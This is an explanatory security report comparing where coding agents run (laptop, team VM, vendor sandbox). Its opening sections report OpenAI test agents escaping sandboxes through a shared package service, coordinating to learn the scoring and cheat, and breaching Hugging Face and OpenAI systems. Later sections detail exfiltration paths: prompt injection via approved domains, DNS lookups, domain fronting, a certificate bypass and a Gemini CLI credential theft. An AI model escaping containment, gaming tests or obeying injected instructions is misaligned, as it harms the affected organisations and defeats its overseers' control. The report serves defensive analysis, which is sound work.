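In July 2026, agents in remote sandboxes at OpenAI broke out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used this service to leave messages for one another, and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

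METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

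OpenAI reports in its technical account that, once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in a single container to administrator or host-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and took credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, which they used to connect an outside machine to the company's private network. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

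The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, some escaped from a container belonging to the package service, gained administrator access to the machine running it and moved through the connected environment. In a separate test the same day, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and access to credentials for the service where OpenAI stores secrets. They then changed OpenAI's cloud settings in a way that may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to inbound connections from the internet. METR did not investigate these later events, so this account is OpenAI's own. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

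On 9 July, an agent that had gained administrator rights on the VM around its sandbox tried to reach the internet from there, but OpenAI's separate network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which OpenAI had provided on purpose. OpenAI concludes that the lack of direct internet access "proved insufficient" because the sandboxes could reach shared services and private network links that led further.

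A team with its own remote agents may have a similar weakness. Many companies run an internal package service, and a firewall that blocks everything else will usually allow connections to it. If that service can reach the internet, or if every sandbox logs in to it with the same credential, as many of OpenAI's did, the sandboxes are less separate than they look on a network diagram. A single agent on a laptop normally fetches packages from public sites and doesn't share an internal service with many other agents. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in VM-based sandboxes with two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

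Monitoring is one of the usual arguments for a remote host, but here it worked only partly. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a scan for open ports in the research environment. Staff traced the scan to the hacking tests and advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On a home network, the scan would probably have raised no alert, but an alert is of little use if staff treat the activity as normal.

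Unlike ordinary coding agents, these agents used a main model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and some could use far more computing effort than OpenAI's customers can buy. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in Codex cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. A developer's own agent is therefore very unlikely to start such an attack unprompted. But an attacker running a model would leave out those safeguards, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

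### One provider, many customers

A vendor's sandboxes add a risk that a laptop doesn't have, because many customers share the same provider. An attacker who rents a sandbox could try to break out of its VM into another customer's, or could attack something that all the sandboxes rely on, such as a storage system or the software that starts them. The events at OpenAI suggest that attacks on these shared systems deserve at least as much attention as VM escapes.

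The same incident is mildly reassuring about one commercial provider. On Modal, a cloud platform that runs customers' code, the agents found an application that its owner had left open to the internet without a login. They took full control of that customer's container and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its own platform and the isolation around the container held. This was a weak test, because the agents wanted answers to their tasks and a place to work from, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention any attempt to reach Modal's other customers. The isolation also didn't protect the application's owner, who was responsible for securing access to it.

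Anthropic tries to limit attacks between tenants by giving each Cowork session its own temporary sandbox, which shares no state with any other. This is sensible, but customers can't easily check it, and they can't see which internal services the sandboxes share.

If a provider's isolation fails, many customers may be exposed at once. Laptops can share a flaw too, as those running Docker Desktop did in August 2025, but an attacker still has to get hostile code onto each laptop separately. An attacker with an ordinary customer account may already be able to run code on the provider's machines. Attackers might also spend months looking for a flaw that opens ten thousand customers' sandboxes, but few would spend that long on one developer's laptop.

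A vendor may still be a good choice for an individual developer, who cares mainly about the chance that their own code and keys are exposed, because a specialist provider may well keep that chance lower than the developer could. The risk of a vendor-wide failure matters more to a company that moves all its developers to the same vendor, because one failure could then expose all its projects at once. The company can limit the damage by being careful about what it connects to each sandbox. An intruder who breaks into a session sandbox with one repository gets that repository, but could also get into the company's private cloud network if the sandbox has a permanent link to it.

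## How well can outgoing traffic be limited in each place?

A developer can limit an agent's outgoing traffic to a short list of approved destinations on a laptop or a remote host, and the stricter laptop tools do this about as well as a vendor's sandbox. On a laptop, the developer can usually remove the limit, and so can an attacker who takes over the machine. For remote sessions, a company can enforce one policy from outside the session, where the agent can't change it. In both places, data can still leave through an approved destination.

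### Why theft needs a way out

An attacker gains nothing from a secret that an agent has read unless the agent sends it somewhere or uses it on the attacker's behalf. Blocking the outgoing request would therefore have been enough to stop the attack in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that limits on files and limits on traffic also depend on each other. An agent with open internet access could send out any SSH keys it can read, and one with unrestricted access to files could escape its sandbox and regain internet access. Red Hat's simulated prompt injection showed that a microVM does not replace a limit on traffic.

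### One request, step by step

An egress allowlist names the outside destinations that an agent's traffic may reach. A proxy, which relays traffic between the agent's environment and the internet, usually enforces it. For example, the agent can install a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, only if npm is on the list.

1. The installer finds the proxy's address in its settings and requests a connection to the registry's domain.
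2. The proxy looks for the domain on the list and refuses the connection if it isn't there. Claude Code's laptop proxy can instead ask the user, who can refuse, allow the domain once or Anthropic's software can add it to the list permanently.
3. If the list includes the domain, the proxy connects to the registry. The installer and the registry then encrypt their traffic, so the proxy passes on data that it can't read.
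4. The proxy logs the request, normally with the domain and the decision.

The first step works only if the installer follows the proxy settings. According to Anthropic, common tools such as pip, npm and Git do, but the standard web-request function in Node.js ignores them by default, and hostile code can ignore them too. The proxy therefore has to be the only route for outgoing traffic. One method is to start the container with no network and give it a single socket that leads to a proxy on the host. Another is to use a transparent proxy, which receives redirected connections even from programs that aren't configured to use it.

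Name lookups also need a limit, because a lookup for a name under an attacker's domain normally reaches the attacker's own name server, and the name itself can carry data. OpenAI's research agent used this type of gap to reach an outside chatbot. AWS left a similar gap in the Sandbox mode of AgentCore, its service for running agents. SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor* explains that this mode allowed lookups by design, so it never provided complete isolation, despite its name. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated that code could get data out through these lookups. The security firm BeyondTrust recommends moving sensitive work to a mode that uses the customer's own private cloud network.

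### What a proxy can read

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. A program opening a TLS connection first sends the name of the site, normally unencrypted. A proxy can read this name and the destination's IP address, but not which page the program requests, what it uploads or whose account it uses. Anthropic's built-in proxy for Claude Code allows or blocks connections based on the requested name and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. The firewall in Vercel's remote sandboxes does much the same for ordinary approved domains, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*.

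This allows domain fronting, in which a program gives an approved name at the start of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same servers host both sites, they may deliver the request to the unapproved site. Vercel notes that many hosting providers reject such mismatches, but its firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Approving a narrow domain that shares its servers with nothing else is safer than approving a large hosting service.

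A proxy has to decrypt the requests to read them. It accepts the program's encrypted connection in place of the real site, inspects the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the site. A program would normally reject this because the proxy can't present the site's genuine certificate. The operator therefore has to add a certificate authority (an issuer of certificates) to the list that programs in the agent's environment trust, so that they accept the proxy's certificates. Some programs keep their own list and need separate configuration.

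Vercel creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and discards it when the sandbox stops. It decrypts traffic only for domains where the customer's rules require it, for example to insert a credential. On a laptop, the developer should install such an authority only inside the container. If the laptop's browser also trusted it, anyone who stole its private key could impersonate the developer's bank.

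Decrypting traffic lets the operator approve particular kinds of request instead of a whole domain, but these rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a rule that selects certain requests doesn't block the others, which go to the approved domain unchanged. To block them, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

### Where the rule is enforced

The table compares an agent that has gained full control of its container with one that has also taken over the kernel beneath it.

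| Where the rule runs | Agent controls its container | Agent also controls the kernel beneath |
|---|---|---|
| In the same container | Fails | Fails |
| On a Linux laptop, outside the container | Holds | Fails |
| In the local VM of a Mac or Windows laptop | Holds | Fails |
| On a Mac or Windows laptop, outside the local VM | Holds | Holds until the agent reaches the laptop |
| In a network layer outside a remote sandbox | Holds | Holds unless the agent breaks out of the VM or can change the network's settings |

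A rule inside the container works only while the agent lacks the rights to change it.

A proxy elsewhere on the laptop is much better, but people can weaken it without any technical failure. With Claude Code's built-in sandbox, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the limits on each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the limits. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, which may help users pay more attention to the remaining prompts, but this figure doesn't measure security.

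A local VM helps limit outgoing traffic only if the traffic filter runs outside the part that the agent controls. The SharedRoot researchers gained administrator rights inside Claude Cowork's VM, and an attacker with those rights could probably remove a filter running there. Docker Sandboxes' filter runs on the laptop itself, so it should keep working after the same attack.

Vercel also puts its firewall outside the microVM, on the host machine. Code with administrator rights inside the microVM can't change or disable the firewall, but an attacker who broke out of the microVM might be able to. A separate layer elsewhere in the network protects against that case too. Such a layer stopped the OpenAI agent that had taken over the VM around its sandbox, until the agent found another way out. A team that runs agents on its own VM can get this protection from the cloud provider's firewall, but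 not from a proxy on the VM.

A well-placed filter can still fail because of a bug. GitLab's advisory database records a flaw in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the software behind Claude Code's built-in sandbox. The runtime failed to enforce its network limit when the user had approved no domains, which should have been the strictest setting. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10, in version 0.0.16. Vercel's firewall blocks everything when the list of approved domains is empty, as most users would expect.

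### Theft through an approved domain

Claude Cowork had a list of approved domains when Anthropic released it in January 2026, but the list did not prevent files from being stolen through a domain it allowed. Two days after the release, the security firm PromptArmor published an attack in which instructions hidden in a file in the user's shared folder led Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The list worked as intended, since the upload went to Anthropic's own file service. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the attack to a known weakness in Claude's code environment that Anthropic had not fixed.

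Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic, so Anthropic's domain had to be on the list. The proxy found the files' destination there and let them through. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but concluded that approving a domain is better understood as allowing every function reachable through it. Approving its own domain had also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

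Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to its service and passes only requests with the session token issued to that VM, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

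This fix stops the original attack, which needed only a file and a cooperative model. It would probably be weaker against an agent with administrator rights in the VM, as in SharedRoot, because such an agent might be able to bypass or tamper with the proxy.

The same attack could work against a remote sandbox that checks only domains, because it used nothing on the laptop except the files in the shared folder. Logs might not reveal the attack. Anthropic notes that when a misled agent sends data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

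Anthropic also notes that the part that failed in this case was a proxy it had written itself, while the widely used parts of its products, including the hypervisor and gVisor, had been dependable. This is a reason to be cautious about any new filtering software. For example, Docker Sandboxes had a flaw that could let a malicious add-on send a developer's real API keys to an attacker, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. Docker has fixed the flaw.

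### The certificate flaw in Vercel Sandbox

In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a way to get data out of a sandbox past Vercel's firewall. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) outlines the method. An agent sends a specially made certificate to an approved server, so the firewall registers only a connection to an approved domain. While handling the certificate, the server contacts a machine that the attacker controls and passes on the data.

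According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to patch the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, but could not rule it out.

*Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in August Vercel had already offered up to $1 million in total to researchers who could defeat its sandbox. Getting data past the firewall qualified for a reward, even without escaping the microVM. The programme was due to close by 1 September. AIR thinks the flaw had existed for a long time, which suggests the bounty was not enough to get it fixed.

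A laptop proxy that passes encrypted connections to the same servers would probably have the same weakness, because the leak comes from the approved server. Decrypting the traffic should help in principle, because the proxy makes its own connection to the server and need not pass on the agent's certificate. This is an inference from how such proxies work and has not been tested as a fix, and some services need the program's own certificate to identify it.

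### Package registries and code hosts

Coding agents constantly need package registries and code hosts, which also accept uploads. Anyone with an account can publish a package on a public registry or create a repository on GitHub. An attacker could therefore try the Cowork method again, using hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own account on either service. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com may let data out.

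One answer is to allow access to the registry only for a short time. Vercel's documentation gives the example of a sandbox that starts with open internet access, installs its packages, downloads its data and then loses all access before any untrusted code runs. A hostile package can run code during installation, while the connection is still open, so it is safer to add private data and keys after closing it. This method suits a fixed job better than a coding agent, which may discover halfway through a task that it needs another package. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, notes that the policy can change while the sandbox runs, but then something outside the sandbox has to decide when to reopen the connection.

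A company can instead run its own package service that only allows downloads, or use a decrypting proxy to reject uploads to the public package service. The company's own service can also scan packages before the agent receives them. But if that service has flaws, it gives the agent another way out, as the OpenAI agents showed.

Traffic to code hosts is harder to limit, because the agent has to upload its work. Anthropic's remote version of Claude Code sends all Git traffic through a proxy, which checks the repository and permits only one kind of upload to GitHub, a push to the branch set for the session. An agent could still put a stolen secret in that branch. Only people with access could read it in a private repository, but anyone could read it in a public one.

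### One policy for every session

A company with 200 developers could give each laptop a strict proxy outside the agent's container. It would then have to keep 200 proxies up to date and stop developers from switching them off when an installation fails. With remote sessions, the company or the vendor can enforce one policy outside all the sandboxes and correct a mistake in it once. This is the main advantage of a remote host for limiting outgoing traffic, and it matters more for a company than for a careful developer working alone.

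The advantage exists only if someone sets the policy. Vercel's sandboxes, like Docker's cloud sandboxes, have unrestricted internet access by default.

A shared policy can also become too broad. If one project needs a file-sharing service and another needs an unusual registry, the easiest solution is to approve both for everyone, but each addition gives every agent another place to send data. Vercel lets customers set a separate policy for each sandbox, which avoids this problem if somebody maintains the lists. A company could combine the two by enforcing a short common list and requiring a reason for each project's exceptions.

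## How long does a stolen credential stay useful?

A stolen credential works until it expires or someone revokes it, which may mean an hour for a temporary cloud token and years for a permanent key. Laptops tend to hold longer-lived credentials than remote hosts do, and a vendor's session sandbox usually holds the shortest-lived ones. A short lifetime protects well against an attacker who is slow to use a stolen token, but much less against one who uses it at once, or who stays on the machine and takes each new token as it arrives.

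### Lifetimes on a laptop and on a remote host

Cloud credentials span nearly the whole range of lifetimes. A static key, such as an AWS access key, works until someone disables it. Temporary credentials expire automatically. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a company can set a role's maximum session length to between one and 12 hours. A session lasts one hour by default, and a program can request as little as 15 minutes, according to AWS's comparison of its temporary credentials. If a program uses one role to take on another, the second session lasts at most an hour.

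| Credential | How long it works | On a laptop | On a remote host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static cloud key | Until someone disables it | Often | If someone copies it there |
| Temporary cloud credentials | For an AWS role, 15 minutes to 12 hours | After the developer signs in | Often, and a VM with a role keeps getting new ones |
| Personal GitHub token | Until the expiry date its owner chose, if any | Often | Sometimes, on a team's VM |
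| GitHub token for an automated job | Roughly as long as the job | No | Yes, in build systems |
| Package-publishing token | From minutes to no expiry, depending on the registry and its settings | If the developer publishes packages | In build systems that publish packages |
| Browser session | Set by the website, often days or weeks | Yes | Rarely |
| Refresh token | Usually much longer than the tokens it renews | Often | Sometimes |
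| Vendor's session token | Hours, in Anthropic's cloud sessions | No | Yes |

A program that signs in through a website often receives two tokens, an access token that it sends with each request and a refresh token that it uses to get the next access token. An attacker who copies only the access token loses access when it expires, perhaps within the hour, but one who also copies the refresh token can keep renewing access for as long as the refresh token lasts. Some services issue a new refresh token at each renewal and reject the old one, so a stolen copy stops working if the real owner renews first.

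Laptops accumulate long-lived credentials mostly because people don't want to sign in to everything each morning. With a session sandbox, the start of the session is a natural time to issue new credentials. In Claude Cowork's cloud sessions, Anthropic puts only tokens tied to the session in the sandbox, and these expire within hours. Software on a laptop can work similarly. Cowork's local VM also gets a token for each session, with fewer permissions than the user's own login, and Anthropic notes that revoking the token leaves that login intact.

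A team's remote VM may hold the worst mix of credentials. Its role credentials expire and renew automatically, but a static key that someone copied there for a quick test may still be on the disk and valid two years later.

### The chance that a stolen token still works

Suppose an attacker steals a token with lifetime T at a random moment in its life, and first uses it after a delay D. The time left on the token is equally likely to be anything between zero and T. The token still works if the time left is longer than the delay, so:

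chance that it works = max(0, 1 − D/T)

| Lifetime T | Delay D | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.50 |
| 12 hours | 8 hours | 0.33 |
| 90 days | 8 hours | 0.996 |
| 1 hour | 5 seconds | 0.999 |
| 15 minutes | 5 seconds | 0.994 |

An eight-hour delay is plausible if malware collects credentials overnight and a person looks through them in the morning. By then, a one-hour token will have expired, a 12-hour token will have expired two times out of three, and a 90-day token will almost always still work.

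The last two rows describe an attacker whose software uses the token as soon as it finds it. The chance is then close to one whatever the token's lifetime, so cutting T from an hour to 15 minutes makes almost no difference. Hostile code in an agent's container can easily use a token immediately, and if it can contact the service directly, it doesn't have to send the token elsewhere first.

A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token. On average, a token stolen at a random moment has half its life left, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day one. But a script can delete a database or copy a repository in much less than 30 minutes, so the token's permissions matter as much as its lifetime. If the token can also create users or keys, the attacker can use that time to set up access that doesn't expire.

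The formula depends on three assumptions that often fail. The first is that nobody revokes the token, since revocation would shorten its life. The second is that the theft happens at a random moment, but programs often request a token just before they need it, so an attacker watching the machine may get a fresh one. The third is that the attacker steals only one token. An attacker who stays on the machine has access for the whole stay, plus whatever time remains on the last token taken.

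### The Safe{Wallet} compromise

The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 is a good test of that last assumption. Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, a service that requires several people to approve each transfer. North Korean hackers altered Safe's website so that Bybit's staff approved a transfer to the hackers.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes a statement from Safe saying that the attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked AWS session tokens to get around multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Safe and the security firm Mandiant traced the compromise to 4 February, when the developer downloaded a Docker project, probably after somebody had tricked them into it. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with higher access.

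Safe's AWS sessions were fairly short. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that anyone working on the company's AWS configuration had to repeat MFA every 12 hours. Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, which reconstructs the attack from several published investigations, dates the first intrusion into AWS to 5 February, within about 24 hours of the laptop's compromise. A 12-hour token taken at the very start would have expired before the 24 hours were up.

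The attackers were nevertheless still active in AWS on 17 February. Covering those 12 days would have taken 24 consecutive twelve-hour sessions. Most likely, malware on the laptop let them take a new session after the developer signed in again. Elastic cautions that nobody has published how the attackers obtained the tokens, and mentions signs that they may also have gained a foothold on a machine inside AWS. In that case they would not have needed a new token from the laptop each time.

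The 12-hour limit caused the attackers some trouble. According to heise online, they had to fit their activity around the developer's working hours. They also tried and failed to register their own MFA device, which might have let them start sessions without the laptop. The heise online report describes these attempts as efforts to create an AWS account. The attackers had still altered the website by 19 February, and two days later they took about 400,000 ether, a cryptocurrency.

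A one-hour limit would probably not have protected Safe, because the attackers could have taken tokens more often. A narrower role that stopped the developer's everyday session from changing the live website might have helped, because the attackers would then have needed a second person's account or approval. This is partly a guess, since the developer's exact permissions are not public.

The choice of host could also have mattered, even though the attack did not depend on a coding agent. If the developer had opened the unfamiliar project in a vendor's session sandbox and not signed in to AWS there, there would have been no AWS session for the malware to steal. Opening it on a team's VM with a broad role would have been much worse.

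### A permanent key that failed and a cookie that worked

Google's Mandiant investigated two other thefts by the same group between mid-2024 and early 2025. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025) doesn't name the victims. In both cases the attackers persuaded an employee to run a malicious Docker container on a work computer, then used credentials from that computer to enter the company's cloud account.

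A stolen credential's permissions can matter more than how long it lasts. At one company, attackers found permanent AWS keys in a file but could do little with them, because company policy allowed sensitive operations only with temporary credentials, which required MFA. The attackers then probably stole an employee's browser session cookies, which were shorter-lived but had administrative permissions. They used this access to alter code on the company's website and steal several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency.

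The other victim used Google Cloud, where MFA at first stopped the attackers from using some of the SSH keys they had found. But the stolen account had administrative rights over the project, so the attackers switched off the MFA requirement, got in and switched it back on to avoid notice.

Device-bound sessions, which Google Cloud lists among its additions to MFA, can protect against copied cookies. The website ties the session to a secret key that stays on the user's device, so a copy of the cookie should fail on another machine. Like Anthropic's trusted-device requirement, this does little against an attacker working from the laptop itself.

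### Credential proxies

A credential proxy, like the one that handles GitHub tokens in Anthropic's cloud sessions, makes a key's lifetime less important by keeping the key away from the agent. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker Sandboxes does this on a laptop:

1. The developer stores the real key on the laptop, and the agent sees only a placeholder.
2. The agent sends a request, and the proxy checks whether it is going to a service that should receive a key.
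3. If so, the proxy writes the real key into the request and forwards it.

For encrypted requests, this needs a proxy that decrypts traffic. For services such as Git, Anthropic suggests instead using a separate tool outside the sandbox that accepts the agent's commands and makes the authenticated requests itself. This avoids decrypting traffic, but each service needs its own tool.

With a working proxy, an attacker who takes over the agent cannot copy the key and can use it only while in control of the sandbox, even if the key is permanent. The sandbox's lifetime therefore limits the attacker's access, and that lifetime can be very short on a remote host. Docker lets customers set the lifetime of its cloud sandboxes to between 15 seconds and 24 hours.

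The proxy doesn't stop misuse during that time. If the GitHub token behind it allows deleting repositories, the agent can delete them unless another rule blocks the request. A proxy, like a very short token lifetime, works best with narrow permissions.

Docker's product protects the proxy's stored keys better on a typical laptop than on a typical server. On Mac and Windows it uses the system's password store, and on a Linux desktop it uses the desktop's keyring. On a Linux server without a keyring, it falls back to a file protected only by file permissions. An attacker who escapes from the microVM to a team's server may therefore be able to read the keys directly.

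A developer can instead give Docker a reference to a key in a password manager or AWS's secret store. The proxy then fetches the key when needed and caches it for 55 minutes by default. The cache time doesn't affect how long a stolen copy of the key would work.

Docker also documents ways a real credential can still end up inside the sandbox. Some kits, or packaged configurations for agents, can request the real login token. The proxy doesn't support browser-style logins for agents from third-party kits, so if a developer signs in that way inside the sandbox, the token stays there.

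### The redirected keys in Docker Sandboxes

CVE-2026-136998, the Docker Sandboxes flaw that could expose a developer's real API keys, was in this proxy. Endor Labs published the details on 30 November 2026, the day Docker fixed it.

Each kit lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive the keys. From version 0.43.0, which Docker released on 15 September, the developer had to approve a third-party kit's request, and Docker recorded the approved domains. The flaw was that the proxy never checked this record before sending a key. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), it checked only that the developer had approved the service, then sent the key to whatever domain the current version of the kit listed.

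An attacker could therefore publish a harmless kit, wait for developers to approve it and then change the destination in an update. Developers would see no new prompt, and their approval remained valid even after they deleted the sandbox. Docker's log recorded an allowed connection but did not show that the proxy had added a key to it.

Peyton Kennedy, the researcher who found the flaw, demonstrated it with a dummy key and a test server, and The Hacker News knew of no real attacks. Kennedy tested only Anthropic's integration, but 13 built-in integrations, including those for OpenAI and GitHub, share the same code. On the newest version of the standard severity scale, Kennedy rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rates it 5.6. They disagree about whether the score should include harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is the main concern for a developer choosing how to store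 keys, so Kennedy's score seems more useful.

After this kind of theft, the proxy no longer restricts the attacker to using the key from inside the sandbox. The key works from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so developers may well have stored one powerful key for all their projects. Docker also lets developers limit a key to one sandbox, which makes it easier to give each project a weaker key.

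The flaw affected the local product on Mac, Windows and Linux. Docker's cloud sandboxes keep their secrets in a separate store, and nobody has established whether they ever had the same flaw. The flaw in the local product is not evidence that remote proxies are safer, because a provider's proxy also has to match each key to its proper destination and could have the same flaw.

### Temporary credentials in remote automation

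Remote automation often uses temporary credentials instead of stored keys. Google's *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* recommends this for Gemini CLI in automated GitHub jobs, partly because an API key can have broad permissions, which a thief would inherit.

In the recommended system, Workload Identity Federation, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the job, Google checks the signature, and the job receives in exchange a short-lived token for a Google Cloud service account. Nobody has to store a permanent Google key on GitHub.

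Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, tested how well this worked when the job contained an agent. Google's own Gemini CLI project on GitHub used Gemini to sort issues reported by the public, so anyone could write text that the agent would read. The sign-in step left a file on the job's machine with everything a program needed to start the exchange, including a request token from GitHub.

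The request token's short life was an obstacle at first. Its stated lifetime was six hours, but GitHub stopped accepting it as soon as the job ended. Lisichkin initially tried to get the model to copy the token into the job's log. The model produced only about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters, and even a complete copy would have been useless unless someone reassembled and used it before the job finished.

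A second weakness removed almost all of the delay. The project's settings listed Gemini's permitted tools under a name that the current version of Gemini CLI no longer recognised, so the agent could run any command. Hostile instructions could make it send the whole file out at once and keep the job running while the attacker completed the exchange. In the formula, D fell to almost nothing and the attacker could extend T.

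The theft was much more serious because the service account could act as any other service account in the same Google Cloud project, including one with the powerful Editor role. This excessive permission came from a setup script that Google gave its users, so other organisations may have had the same problem. If the service account had been able to act only as itself, a stolen token would have given access to little more than the issue-sorting job.

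The complete attack ran on a copy of Google's workflow. The copy's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) was relaxed so that the model would reliably attempt the command, so the test shows what the stolen credentials could do but not how often the real agent would have attempted it. Google said the affected project was a separate sandbox for this automation. Google made its first fixes within a week of the report in June 2026, narrowing the permission, tightening the limits on tools and stopping Gemini from reading the credentials file.

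### Revoking a stolen credential

Expiry protects people who never notice a theft, while revocation depends on somebody noticing. For a static key, revocation is the only limit.

After an attack on a laptop, the owner may have to revoke cloud keys, GitHub tokens, publishing tokens and every browser session, usually on a different website for each. Refresh tokens need revoking too, because an attacker may be able to use them to replace a revoked access token. The owner should do this from a clean machine, because any malware still on the laptop can collect the new credentials. In the Safe case, the malware apparently stayed on the laptop for days. Working out what the attacker took can also be difficult. Safe's attackers, for example, removed their malware and cleared the command history.

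Updating software doesn't cancel keys that have already leaked. For the Docker flaw, SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) recommends updating, reviewing old approvals and replacing keys if there are signs of suspicious activity. Because Docker's log would not have shown that a key was stolen, anyone who used third-party kits with an affected version would be safer replacing their keys even without such signs. They also need to recreate any running sandboxes afterwards, because a change to a shared key applies only to new sandboxes.

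Remote hosts can create the same work for their customers. In April 2026, the sandbox provider Daytona fixed a flaw that could expose customers' API keys in sandboxes where code had administrator rights, including sandboxes that used its default image. Daytona (2026) told affected customers to replace their keys, including those in automated build systems, and to check their logs for unfamiliar activity. Daytona could fix the flaw for everyone at once, but the exposed keys stayed valid until each customer replaced them.

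## Where does a compromised package or tool do more damage?

A malicious package does the most damage where it finds a credential that can publish software, which may be on a maintainer's laptop or in a team's build system, and the least in a session sandbox that holds no keys. A laptop tends to expose more unrelated secrets and stay infected for longer. A remote fleet can run the malicious package hundreds of times before anyone notices, but it is easier to clean.

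### One package, from installation to infection

Suppose an agent fixing a bug in a JavaScript project adds a package from npm. It installs the latest version, which an attacker published an hour earlier.

| Step | Container on a laptop | Container on a team's VM | Vendor's session sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The install script runs | In the container | In the container | In the session's VM |
| It looks for secrets | In the project folder and anything else the developer shared | In the project's settings, and often through the VM's cloud role | In the repository and any keys the user added |
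| It sends them out | Usually easy | Easy unless the team filters traffic | Harder if the vendor or customer filters traffic |
| It infects other packages | If it finds a publishing token | If the team also publishes from this VM | Rarely possible |
| It waits for the next session | If the container or the shared folder remains | Likely | Not in the sandbox itself |

A rule against installing very new package versions could prevent this attack, because researchers often catch malicious releases within hours. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) recommends letting new versions sit for a while before adopting them. The rule works equally well on a laptop and on a remote machine, but a company has to get it onto every laptop, while a team can add it to the one image that all its remote sessions start from. In May 2026, malware in TanStack, a set of open-source web development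 libraries, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The company was already introducing a minimum package age, but those two devices did not have it yet, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

npm lets a package run a script during installation, with the rights of whoever started the installation. In the largest attack of 2025, 99% of infections came from a script that ran before the installation itself, as Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports. From version 12, npm blocks such scripts by default. This is a real improvement, but an agent that has just installed a package usually runs the project's tests next, and then the package's ordinary code runs too.

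ChainDrop, a worm that spread through npm in August 2026, searched for secrets using more than 300 patterns, including ones for Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini credentials. A container protects only the secrets kept outside it. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) observes that a microVM with cloud keys in it isn't meaningfully more secure than a container with the same keys. An egress allowlist often doesn't stop malware from sending secrets out, because much of this malware can upload them to GitHub, which most coding agents need to access.

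ChainDrop could publish infected packages only if it found an npm token that had permission to publish and didn't require a second factor. It then infected every package that the token's owner could publish. A coding agent rarely needs such a token, since it can submit its work in a pull request, so malware couldn't spread this way from most agents' containers.

But the worm could also spread through repositories. If it stole a token belonging to a GitHub App (an automated tool with access to repositories), it added hostile hooks to up to 50 branches of each repository the token could reach. Anthropic's cloud sessions of Claude Code limit this damage by letting the agent push only to the session's own branch, whereas a broad GitHub token in a laptop container has no such limit.

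### Nx and the victims' own AI tools

On 26 August 2025, attackers used a publishing token stolen from the build system of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week, to publish malicious versions of it. The versions stayed available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account of the attack. The malicious versions' install script collected sensitive data and uploaded it to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

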